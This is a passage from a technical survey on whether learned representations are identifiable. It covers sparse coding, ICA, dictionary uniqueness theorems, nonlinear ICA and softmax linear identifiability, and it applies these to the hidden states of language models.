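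Training raised the kurtosis of the coefficients from 7, measured with random atoms, to 20. The penalty makes the code sparse with any dictionary, so sparsity alone is not evidence that the atoms match anything in the data. The photographs did not clearly test overcomplete dictionaries, because the dictionary had only 192 atoms and each patch had 256 pixels, although the filter lowered the effective number of dimensions.

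### When sparse coding is ICA

Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, connected the method to ICA by reading E as a probability. Suppose that the coefficients are independent, each with a density p(z) proportional to exp(−βS(z)), and that x equals Dz plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². If λ = 2σ²β, then E is proportional to the negative log probability of x and z together, apart from a constant. The best dictionary is the one that makes the data most probable, counting every code that could have produced them:

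P(x | D) = ∫ P(x | z, D) P(z) dz

Now let the dictionary be square and invertible, and let the noise shrink to zero. Only one code, z = D⁻¹x, can then produce x. Writing W for D⁻¹ and wᵢ for its i-th row, the integral reduces to

P(x | D) = p(w₁ᵀx) · p(w₂ᵀx) · … · |det W|

The logarithm of this, summed over samples, is the infomax likelihood from the previous section, with the sparse prior p as the assumed density of the sources. In this case, infomax and sparse coding solve the same problem, which explains why infomax with a heavy-tailed density gave the coordinates with zeros in them for the four points at the end of that section.

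The methods differ when there are more atoms than dimensions. A line or plane of codes then reproduces x, and the integral over codes becomes intractable. Olshausen and Field replaced the integral with the maximum of its integrand, which is reasonable if the noise is small. Bell and Sejnowski's infomax keeps the exact integral but allows no noise and no extra atoms. If it has more outputs than the data have dimensions, the surplus outputs drop out.

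In infomax, the term log |det W| stops the outputs from collapsing to zero. The approximation used in sparse coding loses this term, so the method has to prevent the same collapse by controlling the lengths of the atoms separately. Olshausen found this fix "rather ad hoc" by comparison.

He also doubted that any linear code of natural images has independent coefficients, and suggested priors that allow for dependence. Dependent coefficients are less of a problem for sparse coding than for ICA, whose identifiability theorem requires independence. But without that theorem, there has to be some other reason to think sparse coding gives the right answer.

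### Whether a known dictionary gives a unique code

Suppose first that we know the true dictionary F, which has n unit-length atoms in d dimensions, and want to recover the code of a data vector. If n is greater than d, infinitely many codes reproduce the vector, but it is possible that only one of them is sparse. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero.

The spark of a dictionary F is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, no two different k-sparse codes can produce the same vector. To prove this, suppose Fz = Fz′ for two k-sparse codes z and z′. Then F(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If z − z′ were not zero, F would have a set of 2k or fewer linearly dependent atoms, which contradicts the assumption that its spark is greater than 2k. So z = z′.

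The condition is also necessary. If some 2k or fewer atoms are linearly dependent, a nontrivial combination of them equals zero, and moving half of its terms to the other side gives two different k-sparse codes for the same vector.

The three atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees have a spark of 3, because no two are parallel but all three add up to zero. One-atom codes are therefore unique, since 3 is greater than 2. Two-atom codes would need a spark above 4 to be unique. For example, the point with code (2, 1, 0) also has the codes (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2), because subtracting the same number from all three coefficients leaves the point unchanged. Every point off the three atom lines has exactly three signed two-atom codes.

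Requiring the coefficients to be non-negative removes the ambiguity. All codes for a point differ by a constant added to every entry, and only one constant makes the smallest entry zero. So (2, 1, 0) is the only non-negative code for its point that uses at most two atoms. The atoms cut the plane into three sectors, and each point's code uses the two atoms that border its sector. Most of the sparse autoencoders in later sections also use non-negative codes.

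Computing the spark of a large dictionary is an NP-hard problem, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, point out, so researchers often use cruder measures. The mutual coherence μ is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. Codes that are k-sparse are unique if

μ(2k − 1) < 1

This holds because, in the table of inner products for any 2k atoms, each row has a 1 on the diagonal and other entries whose absolute values add up to at most μ(2k − 1). If that sum is less than 1, the table is invertible and the atoms are linearly independent. Wang and colleagues state a weaker requirement, μ(k − 1) < 1, but the three atoms are a counterexample. Their coherence is 0.5, so they meet this requirement for k = 2, but signed two-atom codes are not unique.

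Coherence is easy to compute, but the sparsity limit it guarantees is often far below the true one. Ten thousand random directions in 768 dimensions have a spark of 769 with probability one, so in principle codes with up to 384 active atoms are unique. Their coherence is about 0.2, which guarantees uniqueness only up to two active atoms. The lowest possible coherence for 10,000 atoms in this space is at least about 0.035, which would extend the guarantee to 14.

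The spark has the opposite fault. It counts exact dependence only, so a set of atoms that is very nearly dependent passes, and a trace of noise could then change the code completely. The restricted isometry property rules out near-dependence too. It requires a number δ below 1 such that, for every code z with at most 2k nonzero entries,

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Fz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

This means the dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. Applying the left-hand inequality to the difference between two k-sparse codes shows that if their reconstructions are within ε of each other, the codes are within ε/√(1 − δ) of each other. With δ = 0.5, the codes are at most 41% farther apart than their reconstructions.

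Many kinds of random dictionary have this property once d is at least Ck log(n/k), where C is a constant. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) takes this standard result as its starting point. The number of dimensions therefore has to grow roughly with the number of features active at once, and only logarithmically with the total number of features. This makes superposition a plausible way to store information that a sparse decoder could recover.

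### Whether the data determine the dictionary

An interpretability researcher observes vectors x = Fz but knows neither the true dictionary F nor the k-sparse codes z. A learning algorithm may find a different dictionary D whose k-sparse codes also reproduce every vector exactly. D can always differ from F in the order and scale of its atoms, and the question is whether it can differ in any other way.

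In the plane, different dictionaries can give every point a unique non-negative code with at most two atoms. If the true atoms lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, atoms at 10, 130 and 250 degrees also do this, as do atoms at 0, 100 and 230. The same is true of any three atoms with no gap of 180 degrees or more between neighbours. When the data fill the plane, the two-atom limit therefore can't identify the true dictionary, but the average number of active atoms may. If many points use only one true atom, those points lie along three rays, and a dictionary with no atom along one of these rays needs two atoms for each point on it.

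If data in three dimensions are built from three linearly independent atoms, with two active at a time, every data vector lies on one of three planes through the origin, one for each pair of atoms. With enough data, one can identify the planes and find the atoms where they intersect. For example, the plane for atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane for atoms 1 and 3 along the direction of atom 1. This method fails in two dimensions because each pair of atoms spans the entire plane.

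Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, turned this geometry into a theorem. The support of a code is the set of atoms that it uses. As Hillar and Sommer report the theorem, its conditions are:

- every code has exactly k nonzero entries
- each possible support of k atoms occurs in at least k + 1 codes
- any k + 1 codes with the same support span k dimensions
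- any k + 1 codes with different supports span k + 1 dimensions

The last two conditions allow the data vectors to be sorted by support, since k + 1 vectors are linearly dependent only if they share the same support. If the dictionary also has a spark above 2k, it is unique except for order and scale. However, the theorem assumes the same conditions for any alternative dictionary and its codes, so it does not rule out an alternative that violates them.

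Hillar and Sommer closed this gap with a counting argument, published in a journal in 2015, that allows any rival dictionary and any k-sparse codes. If there are T possible supports of size k and the data contain kT suitably varied vectors from one true support, the rival dictionary's codes for those vectors use at most T supports, so at least k of the vectors share one. Those k vectors span the full k-dimensional subspace of the true support, so the rival's support spans the same subspace. Once every subspace is matched, intersecting the subspaces matches the individual atoms.

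This version works for every dictionary that meets the spark condition, but it needs kT² vectors in total. For a given dictionary and randomly drawn coefficients, k + 1 vectors from each support are enough with probability one.

The theorem implies that any algorithm that reproduces such data exactly with k-sparse codes must have found the true dictionary. Hillar and Sommer also warn against judging a dictionary by how its atoms look. When researchers compressed image patches with a random matrix and then applied sparse coding, the atoms looked like noise. But correlating the coefficients with the original patches recovered the familiar edges, because the codes were correct. For hidden states, this suggests checking which inputs activate an atom before dismissing it.

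The amount of data required grows with the number of supports. With 100 atoms and three active at a time, there are 161,700 supports, so the random version needs 646,800 vectors. With 768 atoms and ten active, it needs about 2 × 10²³. Hillar and Sommer say computer experiments suggest that far less data is enough in practice and that the method tolerates some noise, but their theorems don't prove either claim.

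A missing support is a more serious problem than a small sample. Suppose the earlier features "animal", active on 10% of tokens, and "dog", active on 2% and always together with "animal", have orthogonal directions. The true dictionary uses 12 active coefficients per 100 tokens. A rival dictionary that keeps the "animal" atom but replaces "dog" with an atom along the sum of the two directions uses only 10, because each dog token needs one atom instead of two. With unit-length atoms and the penalty |z|, the totals are 12 and 10.8. Sparse coding therefore favors the rival, whose "animal" atom is inactive on dog tokens. ICA made a similar mistake because the two features were correlated, but sparse coding makes it because "dog" never appears without "animal", and more text will not supply that missing combination.

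The uniqueness theorem still applies to features that are correlated but sometimes occur separately, provided every support is present. This advantage over ICA is smaller in practice than it looks, because the theorem limits the number of active atoms in each vector, while most algorithms penalise total activity. An algorithm that simply counts active atoms will still merge two features if they occur together more often than one of them occurs alone.

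### An efficient algorithm for square dictionaries

In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) studied how many samples determine a dictionary with as many atoms as dimensions, and how to find it in a reasonable time. They assumed that there is no noise and that each coefficient is nonzero with the same small probability, independently of the others, with random values symmetric about zero. ICA could already recover such a dictionary from unlimited data, because the coefficients are independent and non-Gaussian. Spielman and colleagues proved that a constant times n log n samples are enough to determine a dictionary of n atoms. For 768 atoms, n log n is about 5,100, whereas the earlier argument required 2 × 10²³ samples with ten active atoms.

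The improvement comes from looking at each feature across all samples instead of each sample across all features. If two features are independent and each is active on 5% of samples, any mixture of them is nonzero on 9.75%. Mixtures are active more often than the features themselves, just as they had lower kurtosis in ICA, so the sparsest linear readouts of the data are the true features. When features are very rare, n log n samples is close to the minimum, because each atom has to appear at least once before anyone can learn it.

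Their algorithm, ER-SpUD, finds these sparse readouts with linear programming. For a data vector r, it finds the readout w whose values over all the data have the smallest total absolute value, subject to wᵀr = 1. Each unit of weight on any true feature adds about the same amount to this total, and the feature with the largest coefficient in r needs the least weight to meet the constraint, so the solution reads out only that feature. The algorithm repeats this for every data vector and keeps the n sparsest results that are linearly independent.

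If all nonzero coefficients have the same size, no feature stands out, so a second version uses the sum of two data vectors. When the vectors share one active feature with the same sign, its coefficient in the sum is twice as large as the rest.

Spielman and colleagues proved that ER-SpUD works with up to about √n active features per sample, which is 28 for n = 768, ignoring an unspecified constant. Above about √(n log n), or 71, algorithms of this kind fail with high probability. The proof also requires on the order of n² log² n samples, or 26 million, though they conjectured that n log n would be enough. A dataset may therefore be large enough to determine a dictionary but too small to guarantee that a known algorithm will find it.

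### Independence with more sources than dimensions

ICA can also partly handle more sources than dimensions. In *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation*, which includes results from a letter with Visa Koivunen, Eriksson (2004) distinguishes two properties that coincide in standard ICA. A model is identifiable if the data determine the directions in the mixing matrix, except for order and scale, and separable if a linear map can recover the sources.

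Separating the sources requires essentially the conditions of Comon's theorem, but the directions can also be identified under other conditions. If no two directions are parallel and no source is Gaussian, the distribution of the data determines all the directions, however many there are. When there are more sources than dimensions, even one Gaussian source breaks this guarantee, so it doesn't cover Gaussian noise.

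The three atoms in the plane show how this can happen. If their strengths are independent and usually near zero, the data form three streaks through the origin, and we can read the atoms' directions from the streaks. But even if we know the directions exactly, we can't tell whether a given point between two streaks came from (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) or one of infinitely many other codes.

The data may at least determine how each source is distributed. Eriksson gives several sufficient conditions for this. Under one of them, the matrices fᵢfᵢᵀ, formed from the products of each direction's entries, must be linearly independent. In d dimensions this allows up to d(d + 1)/2 sources, or 3 in the plane and 295,296 in 768 dimensions. The three atoms at 120 degrees meet this requirement. The sources must also be non-Gaussian and have characteristic functions (the Fourier transforms of their distributions)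 that are never zero. Any feature that is exactly zero more than half the time meets this last requirement. These results assume exact independence and complete knowledge of the distribution, so they limit what independence could reveal but don't estimate how much data is needed.

Overcomplete ICA has to use a prior to estimate the strengths. *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* (Lewicki and Sejnowski, 1997) used a Laplacian prior, whose density falls off as exp(−|z|). Without noise, the most probable code is then the one with the smallest total absolute value. For the point above, that is (1, 0, −1), with a total of 2. If the true code was (2, 1, 0), with a total of 3, the estimate is wrong even though the dictionary is exactly right and the prior correctly gives (1, 0, −1) the higher probability.

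*Learning Overcomplete Representations* (Lewicki and Sejnowski, 2000) presented this approach as a generalisation of ICA that also handles noise. With a sparse prior and Gaussian noise, it is the model that Olshausen had derived for sparse coding. Overcomplete ICA and sparse coding therefore differ more in emphasis than in the model itself. Both usually use a prior that is independent and sparse, but ICA researchers start from independence and sparse coding researchers start from sparsity.

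The standard forms of the two methods differ more, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Standard ICA | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Essential, since identification rests on it | Part of the usual prior; Hillar and Sommer's theorem needs varied supports instead |
| Sparsity | Unnecessary; any non-Gaussian distribution will do, with at most one Gaussian source | Essential, with few active atoms per data vector |
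| Number of features | At most one per dimension; overcomplete ICA can identify more directions but must estimate the strengths | May exceed the number of dimensions |
| Sign | Strengths may have either sign, and the sign of each output is arbitrary | Either sign in the original method; requiring non-negative codes can remove ambiguity |
| Noise | None in the basic model | Gaussian noise in the model, but none in the exact uniqueness theorems |

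## What training determines about a representation, 1999 to 2026

ICA and sparse coding both model a hidden state as a linear combination of features. A hidden state may fit that model, but the network computes it from text or pixels through many nonlinear layers, and another training run on the same data could produce different hidden states. The features a researcher finds in one network might therefore be specific to that run. A theory of what training determines has to cover nonlinear functions, and its first result was discouraging.

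### Why independence is not enough

Suppose independent sources s produce the data x through an unknown invertible function f, so that x = f(s). When f is a matrix, Comon's theorem usually allows linear ICA to find the sources from independence alone. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) showed that independence is not enough when f can be any invertible function, because there are always infinitely many solutions. They also explained how to construct families of these solutions.

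Almost any pair of continuous variables, x₁ and x₂, can be transformed into two independent outputs. The first output is x₁ itself. The second is the rank of x₂ among all samples with the same value of x₁, expressed as a fraction from 0 to 1. These fractions are spread evenly over that range whatever the value of x₁, so they are independent of it.

For example, let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the data be x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁s₂. Starting from x₁, the recipe correctly returns s₁ and s₂. Starting from x₂, it returns s₁s₂ and ln s₂ / (ln s₁ + ln s₂), which are also exactly independent, though each mixes both sources. Nothing in the data favours the first answer over the second. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the recipe produces independent outputs even when the sources are dependent. Independent outputs are therefore no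 evidence that a nonlinear method has found the true sources.

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues gave a version of the argument that applies directly to variational autoencoders. In these networks, an encoder maps each input to a few latent variables, which usually follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and a decoder maps them back. Applying a rotation Q to the latents leaves their distribution unchanged, and a decoder that first applies the inverse of Q generates the same data, so every rotation fits the data equally well.

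Choosing non-Gaussian latents helps in linear ICA but not here. A nonlinear function can convert each latent to a Gaussian one, a rotation can mix them, and a second set of functions can convert each coordinate back to its original distribution. Each new latent then depends on all of the old ones, but the new latents are still independent and have exactly the same distributions, so measuring kurtosis could not detect the change.

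In practice, variational autoencoders often settle on particular axes. In 2019, Rolínek and colleagues traced this to a simplification in the encoder, which outputs a Gaussian distribution over the latents for each input, usually with a diagonal covariance to reduce computation. With a linear decoder, x = Wz plus noise of variance one, the exact distribution of z given x has inverse covariance I + WᵀW, which is diagonal only if the columns of W are perpendicular. If perpendicular columns have lengths 2 and 1, the diagonal entries are 5 and 2. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees changes both diagonal entries to 3.5 and makes the off-diagonal entries 1.5 (up to sign). A diagonal covariance can't represent this, and the training objective gets worse by about 0.10 nats (units of natural-log probability) per input. If the perpendicular columns have equal lengths, every rotation gives the same objective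 value. The simplification therefore favours the axes that PCA would choose, which need not be the true sources.

### Time, side information and contrast

Extra information about the sources can remove the ambiguity. Time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2016, cuts a time series into segments and trains a network to classify each sample by segment. The method assumes that the sources are independent within each segment and that their distributions, for instance their variances, change between segments in sufficiently varied ways. The last hidden layer of an optimal network then contains an unknown linear mixture of fixed functions of the individual sources, such as their squares. Linear ICA can undo this mixing if the changes between segments are independent across sources.

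An example with two Gaussian sources shows why changes in variance between segments help identify the rotation. If both sources have variance 1 in the first segment, the samples form a circular cloud that looks the same under every rotation. If the variances are 4 and 1 in the second segment, the cloud is an ellipse, and coordinates along axes that are 45 degrees off have a covariance of 1.5 (up to sign) instead of zero. If both variances had risen to 4, the cloud would have stayed circular and the rotation could not have been identified.

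*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls nonlinear ICA "seriously unidentifiable" without temporal or similar structure, and replaces the segment number with any observed side information, such as a class label. The iVAE, an identifiable variational autoencoder that Khemakhem and colleagues presented in 2020, builds the same idea into its prior. Its latents must be independent given the side information, which must take enough values with different effects on each latent.

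Another remedy is to restrict the mixing function. According to *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), the 1999 paper also proved that two sources are identifiable up to rotation if the mixing is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles locally. The 2022 paper recovers each source up to a separate invertible function without side information, but only under assumptions about the mixing process.

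Text has plenty of side information, including the language, the author and the position in a document. But the features of text are probably not independent given this information, since "dog" implies "animal" in every language and document. Tokens are also discrete, so they cannot be a smooth invertible function of continuous latents. These theorems show that training can in principle determine a nonlinear representation, but they do not apply to a language model as it stands.

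Contrastive learning gets its side information from pairs of views. It trains an encoder to recognise which of many candidates is a second view of the same thing, such as another crop of the same photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues proved in 2021 that this can recover the latents up to a rotation. They assume that the latents z are spread uniformly over a unit sphere, that different latents produce different data, and that the second view's latent w has density proportional to exp(κ z·w) given z. The encoder must also place its outputs on a sphere.

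Let h(z) be the encoder's output for data with latent z, and let it score a pair by h(z)·h(w)/τ, where τ is a fixed scale. With unlimited candidates, the best score equals the log density of true pairs, apart from a term c that may depend on z:

h(z)·h(w)/τ = κ z·w + c(z)

If τ = 1/κ, setting w = z makes both inner products 1 and gives c(z) = 0. The encoder then preserves every inner product, so h must be a rotation or a reflection.

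The uniform distribution on a sphere is unchanged by rotation, so ICA could not then find the axes. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, also object that nobody can check the assumption about pairs without knowing the true latents. Ordinary language-model training lacks both the paired views and the sphere.

### Equal probabilities imply a linear map

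*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* proves a theorem about softmax models that applies much more closely to language models, because it makes no assumption about latents. The theorem compares two trained models, and its proof is only a few lines long.

Let f(x) be the hidden state that the last layer produces for the context x, after any final normalisation, and let g(y) be the vector that the output layer assigns to token y. Both have d entries. The model computes

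p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. For two tokens a and b, Z(x) cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, which leaves

log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

Suppose that a second model, with functions f* and g*, gives the same probabilities for every context. Then

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g*(a) − g*(b))·f*(x)

Choose d pairs of tokens. Collect the d differences for the first model as the columns of a square matrix L, and those for the second as the columns of L*. The d equations become

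Lᵀ f(x) = L*ᵀ f*(x)

If L and L* are both invertible, then f*(x) = A f(x), where A = (L*ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ. L and L* depend on the tokens but not on the context, so the same A works for every context. The last-layer representation is therefore identifiable up to an invertible linear map.

The diversity condition is invertibility, which requires at least d + 1 possible outputs, where d is the dimension of the hidden state. Language models should meet this requirement easily, since even the smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A ten-class image classifier with a 512-dimensional last layer has too few outputs, so some directions in its hidden state affect no probability ratio, and the loss alone cannot constrain them. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about a predictor with optimal token probabilities, whose hidden state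 can still vary along any direction that has no effect on the output layer's result.

The matrix A does not have to be a rotation. For example, if three tokens have output vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the hidden state (1, 2) gives them scores of 0, 1 and 2. Replacing every hidden state (p, q) with (p + q, q), and the output vectors with (0, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 1), changes this hidden state to (3, 2) but leaves the scores unchanged. It also changes the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The probabilities therefore do not determine whether two features are orthogonal or how large the cosine similarity between two hidden states is, although researchers often use cosine similarity to measure similarity of meaning.

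The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers. If the later layers are flexible enough, a network can apply an invertible nonlinear function to a middle layer and undo it in the next without changing any output probability. Roeder and colleagues looked for this difference between the last layer and earlier ones in the four public sizes of GPT-2. They collected hidden states for about 2,000 sentences at the last layer and three earlier ones, reduced them to between 16 and 768 principal components, and measured the correlation between the best-matching linear directions in each pair of models. The last layers correlated much more strongly than the earlier ones.

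This agrees with the theorem but does not test it strictly. The four models have hidden states of different sizes and assign different probabilities, so no pair satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The experiment better fits a weaker claim, that models with similar output tasks end up with linearly similar last layers.

### From a linear map to a set of axes

Linear ICA can remove the linear ambiguity that the softmax theorem leaves. If the last layers of two models satisfy f*(x) = A f(x), whitening both reduces A to a rotation, as it does with the mixing matrix in linear ICA.

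Suppose the first model's last-layer state is an invertible linear mixture of independent features, at most one of them Gaussian. The second model's state is then another such mixture of the same features, so ICA recovers them from both. Although ICA is linear, this result also covers nonlinear networks, because the two models' matching probabilities imply that their last-layer states are linearly related.

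Sparse features in a language model would meet ICA's condition that at most one source is Gaussian, but they are unlikely to be independent, and superposition would make their mixture non-invertible.

Some properties of a representation can be established without ICA because invertible linear maps preserve them. Marconato and colleagues studied these in *All or none: Identifiable linear properties of next-token predictors in language modeling* (2025). If the difference between the output vectors of "king" and "queen" is parallel to that between "man" and "woman" in one model, the two differences are parallel in every equivalent model, because linear maps keep parallel lines parallel. Linear readouts also carry over, but right angles, equal lengths and alignment with the coordinate axes may not.

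Marconato and colleagues also dropped the diversity condition. According to Nelson and colleagues, the linear relation then holds on a subspace of the representation, so models of different widths can be compared. The result still requires the models to give identical probabilities, which separately trained language models never do.

### Latents and concepts behind the labels

The softmax derivation can also compare a trained network with the process that produced the data. Reizinger and colleagues used this in *Cross-entropy is all you need to invert the data generating process* (2025), which deals with ordinary classifiers. They assume that the inputs in each class come from latents clustered around a class direction on a sphere, with the same spread for every class. If direction m stands for class c, the density of a latent z in that class is proportional to exp(κ m·z). With equally common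 classes, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | z) = exp(κ m·z) / (the sum of the same expression over all classes)

This has the form of a softmax model with hidden state z and output vector κm. With unlimited data, a classifier that minimises cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, must match these probabilities. The derivation above then applies with the true latents in place of the second model. If the class directions are diverse enough, the classifier's last layer therefore equals the true latents up to a linear map.

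Reizinger and colleagues trained a classifier on real images, treating each image as its own class, and found that a linear readout could decode concepts from the classifier. Nelson and colleagues note that this does not clearly show that single coordinates match single latents. For a language model, the classes would be next tokens, and the latents for all contexts that precede "the" would need to be scattered around one direction. That seems unlikely, since such contexts share little beyond the grammar of what comes next.

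In *I predict therefore I am* (2025), Yuhang Liu and colleagues proposed two assumptions that suit text better: discrete concepts generate the text, and a context need not reveal its concepts with certainty. They concluded that the hidden state of a good next-token predictor approximates the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the context, up to an invertible linear map.

A simple case shows where the logarithms come from. Suppose that the next token depends on the context only through a concept, and that each token y all but reveals the value c of that concept. Then p(y | x) is approximately p(y | c) p(c | x), and

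log p(y | x) ≈ log p(y | c) + log p(c | x)

The first term on the right is constant for each token. The softmax scores are linear in the hidden state, so the hidden state must encode log p(c | x) linearly. The approximation is good for a token like "photosynthesis" and poor for "the", which is compatible with almost any topic. Even where it holds, the log probabilities of different concepts need not be independent, so ICA could still return mixtures of them.

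### Nearly equal probabilities are not enough

Everything since the softmax derivation assumes that two models assign exactly equal probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' probabilities does not guarantee that their hidden states are nearly related by a linear map. KL divergence, the usual measure of closeness, averages the difference between the two models' log probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities.

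KL divergence weights differences in log probability by the token's probability, so even a large disagreement about a rare token adds little to it. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the disagreement adds only about 0.000006 nats. But the two log probabilities differ by 6.9, and the linear map in the softmax theorem depends on log probability ratios. Training therefore hardly penalises this disagreement, even though it can spoil the linear relation.

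Nielsen and colleagues constructed two models with nearly the same predictions but very different hidden states. In both, each hidden state points roughly towards the output vector of its correct label. For the second model, they swapped which labels sit next to each other and moved each cluster of hidden states along with its label. For a suitable swap, no linear map relates the two arrangements. They then lengthened all the output vectors, which made both models almost certain of the correct label. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 lowered the KL divergence between the models' predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which would be 1 if a linear map related the hidden states exactly, never rose above 0.001.

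So if each input in a dataset has a single label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to the minimum loss while their representations are far from linearly equivalent. Text is close to this case because most long contexts occur only once in a corpus. Its next-token distributions also tend to give most tokens negligible probability, as *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) notes.

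Whether training produces such pairs is less clear. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional last layer. In one run, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another, between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, while the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The experiment shows that equally good models can have different internal representations, but these two models also differed considerably in their outputs. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which is large given that guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. There are also few ways to keep ten clusters apart in a plane, and a layer with hundreds of dimensions might behave differently.

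Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance between models, which compares the variation in log probabilities for every label but one and gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between suitably transformed last layers is at most 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions. The dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so in 768 dimensions the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.00065. Even the CIFAR-10 models, with two dimensions, were too far apart for the bound to apply. In a separate test on artificial data, with twenty seeds at each of several widths, wider networks were closer to one another in both this distance and their hidden states. Larger networks may therefore agree more than the theory currently guarantees, but the main experiments did not include a language model.

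### Consistent and correct are different

Identifiability has meant two things so far. The softmax theorem establishes that two trained models agree with each other, which Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability. The result about clustered latents establishes that a trained model agrees with the process that generated the data, which they call structural identifiability. They give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. With unlimited data, every analyst gets the same line, so the line is statistically identifiable even though it differs from the curve.

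ICA on hidden states can fail in the same way. If two models represent "animal" and "dog", ICA may return "animals other than dogs" from both, because the correlation between the features is the same in both. A researcher might mistake this agreement for evidence that the networks use the component, when it shows only that the component is reproducible. Nelson and colleagues proved that if two models' representations are approximately related by a linear map, whitening and ICA give individual components that approximately match, up to order and sign. The proof does not require the features to be independent, but it requires ICA to reach a well-separated optimum.

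Their main theorem tries to go beyond the last layer. Let g be the function that the later layers compute from a middle layer's hidden state. If two runs produce the same outputs, one can pass from the first run's hidden states to the second's by applying the first run's g and then the inverse of the second run's. Suppose that each g changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. The combined map then changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)², and a map that nearly preserves all distances is close to a rotation plus a shift. The theorem bounds the remaining error by

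ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

where Δ is the largest distance between two hidden states and c depends only on the dimension.

The bound is very loose. Nelson and colleagues give c as about 18.8 in three dimensions. If the later layers distort distances by at most 1%, the error bound is 2.7 times Δ, the largest distance in the space, so it guarantees nothing. To guarantee an error below a tenth of Δ, L would have to be about 0.000014. In small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, with two latent dimensions, the hidden states of separate runs did come closer to a rotation of each other as the decoder distorted distances less.

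For language models, the other assumptions are also demanding:

- Later layers must turn different hidden states into different outputs, but they also read the states of earlier tokens through attention, so one token's state does not fix the output by itself.
- The set of possible hidden states must be convex. If no context is ever fully French and fully German at once, states between the two may never occur.
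- The runs must agree exactly on the output of g. The proof for GPT-style models takes this output to be the last layer, which the softmax theorem determines only up to a linear map. If that map stretches the space, the argument does not appear to yield a rotation for the earlier layer.

Nelson and colleagues measured agreement between independently trained copies of the same model. Their language model experiment used the last layer of Pythia-160M, where the softmax theorem applies, so it does not test their claim about earlier layers. They tried several ways of mapping one copy's hidden states onto the other's and recorded the average remaining error as a share of the largest distance between states.

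| How the copies were matched | Average error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|
| Reordering coordinates and flipping signs | 0.219 |
| ICA on each copy, then reordering and flipping signs | 0.202 |
| Best rotation, with one overall scale | 0.150 |
| Best linear map | 0.131 |

A general linear map did only slightly better than a rotation, although the theorem would allow the two to differ widely. Nelson and colleagues describe the linear fit as excellent, but the table does not seem to support this. The best linear map removed only 40% of the error that remained after reordering, and they fitted and measured it on data from the models' training set. ICA achieved a quarter of the improvement that the best rotation did, compared with 59% for an image autoencoder. ICA had a harder task because it worked without information about which states in the two copies belonged together.

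Agreement with the true latents needs stronger assumptions. The latents must be independent and non-Gaussian, the autoencoder must reconstruct its inputs perfectly, and the process that generates the data must roughly preserve distances. A white square moving across a black image meets this last condition because each small step changes the same number of pixels, so equal changes in position are equal distances along the set of images. One score measures how far each coordinate encodes a single true factor. On four collections of rendered or photographed scenes, applying ICA to a plain autoencoder raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65. The β-VAE, a leading method designed for this purpose, scored 0.59. These are best-case figures because the settings for all the methods were selected using true labels.

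Nelson and colleagues tested ICA on microscope images of cells, for which the true latents are unknown. They trained classifiers to tell genetically altered cells from normal ones on some experimental plates and tested them on others. For alterations to the gene MTOR, accuracy (measured as the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.663 with the original coordinates, 0.690 after whitening with PCA, and 0.705 after a further rotation by ICA. As a control, they rotated the whitened coordinates randomly, which gave 0.679. All three whitened versions contain the same information, so ICA's higher accuracy came from its axes.

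## Whether a network's own coordinates are special, 2013 to 2026

ICA and sparse coding search for new directions without regard to the coordinates in which a network stores its hidden states. The search would be unnecessary if the features already lay along those coordinates, but early evidence suggested that they did not. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them in image classifiers. If that is right, a neuron that seems to detect dogs is no more special than a random combination of neurons that also seems to.

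### Rotating a layer and counting concepts

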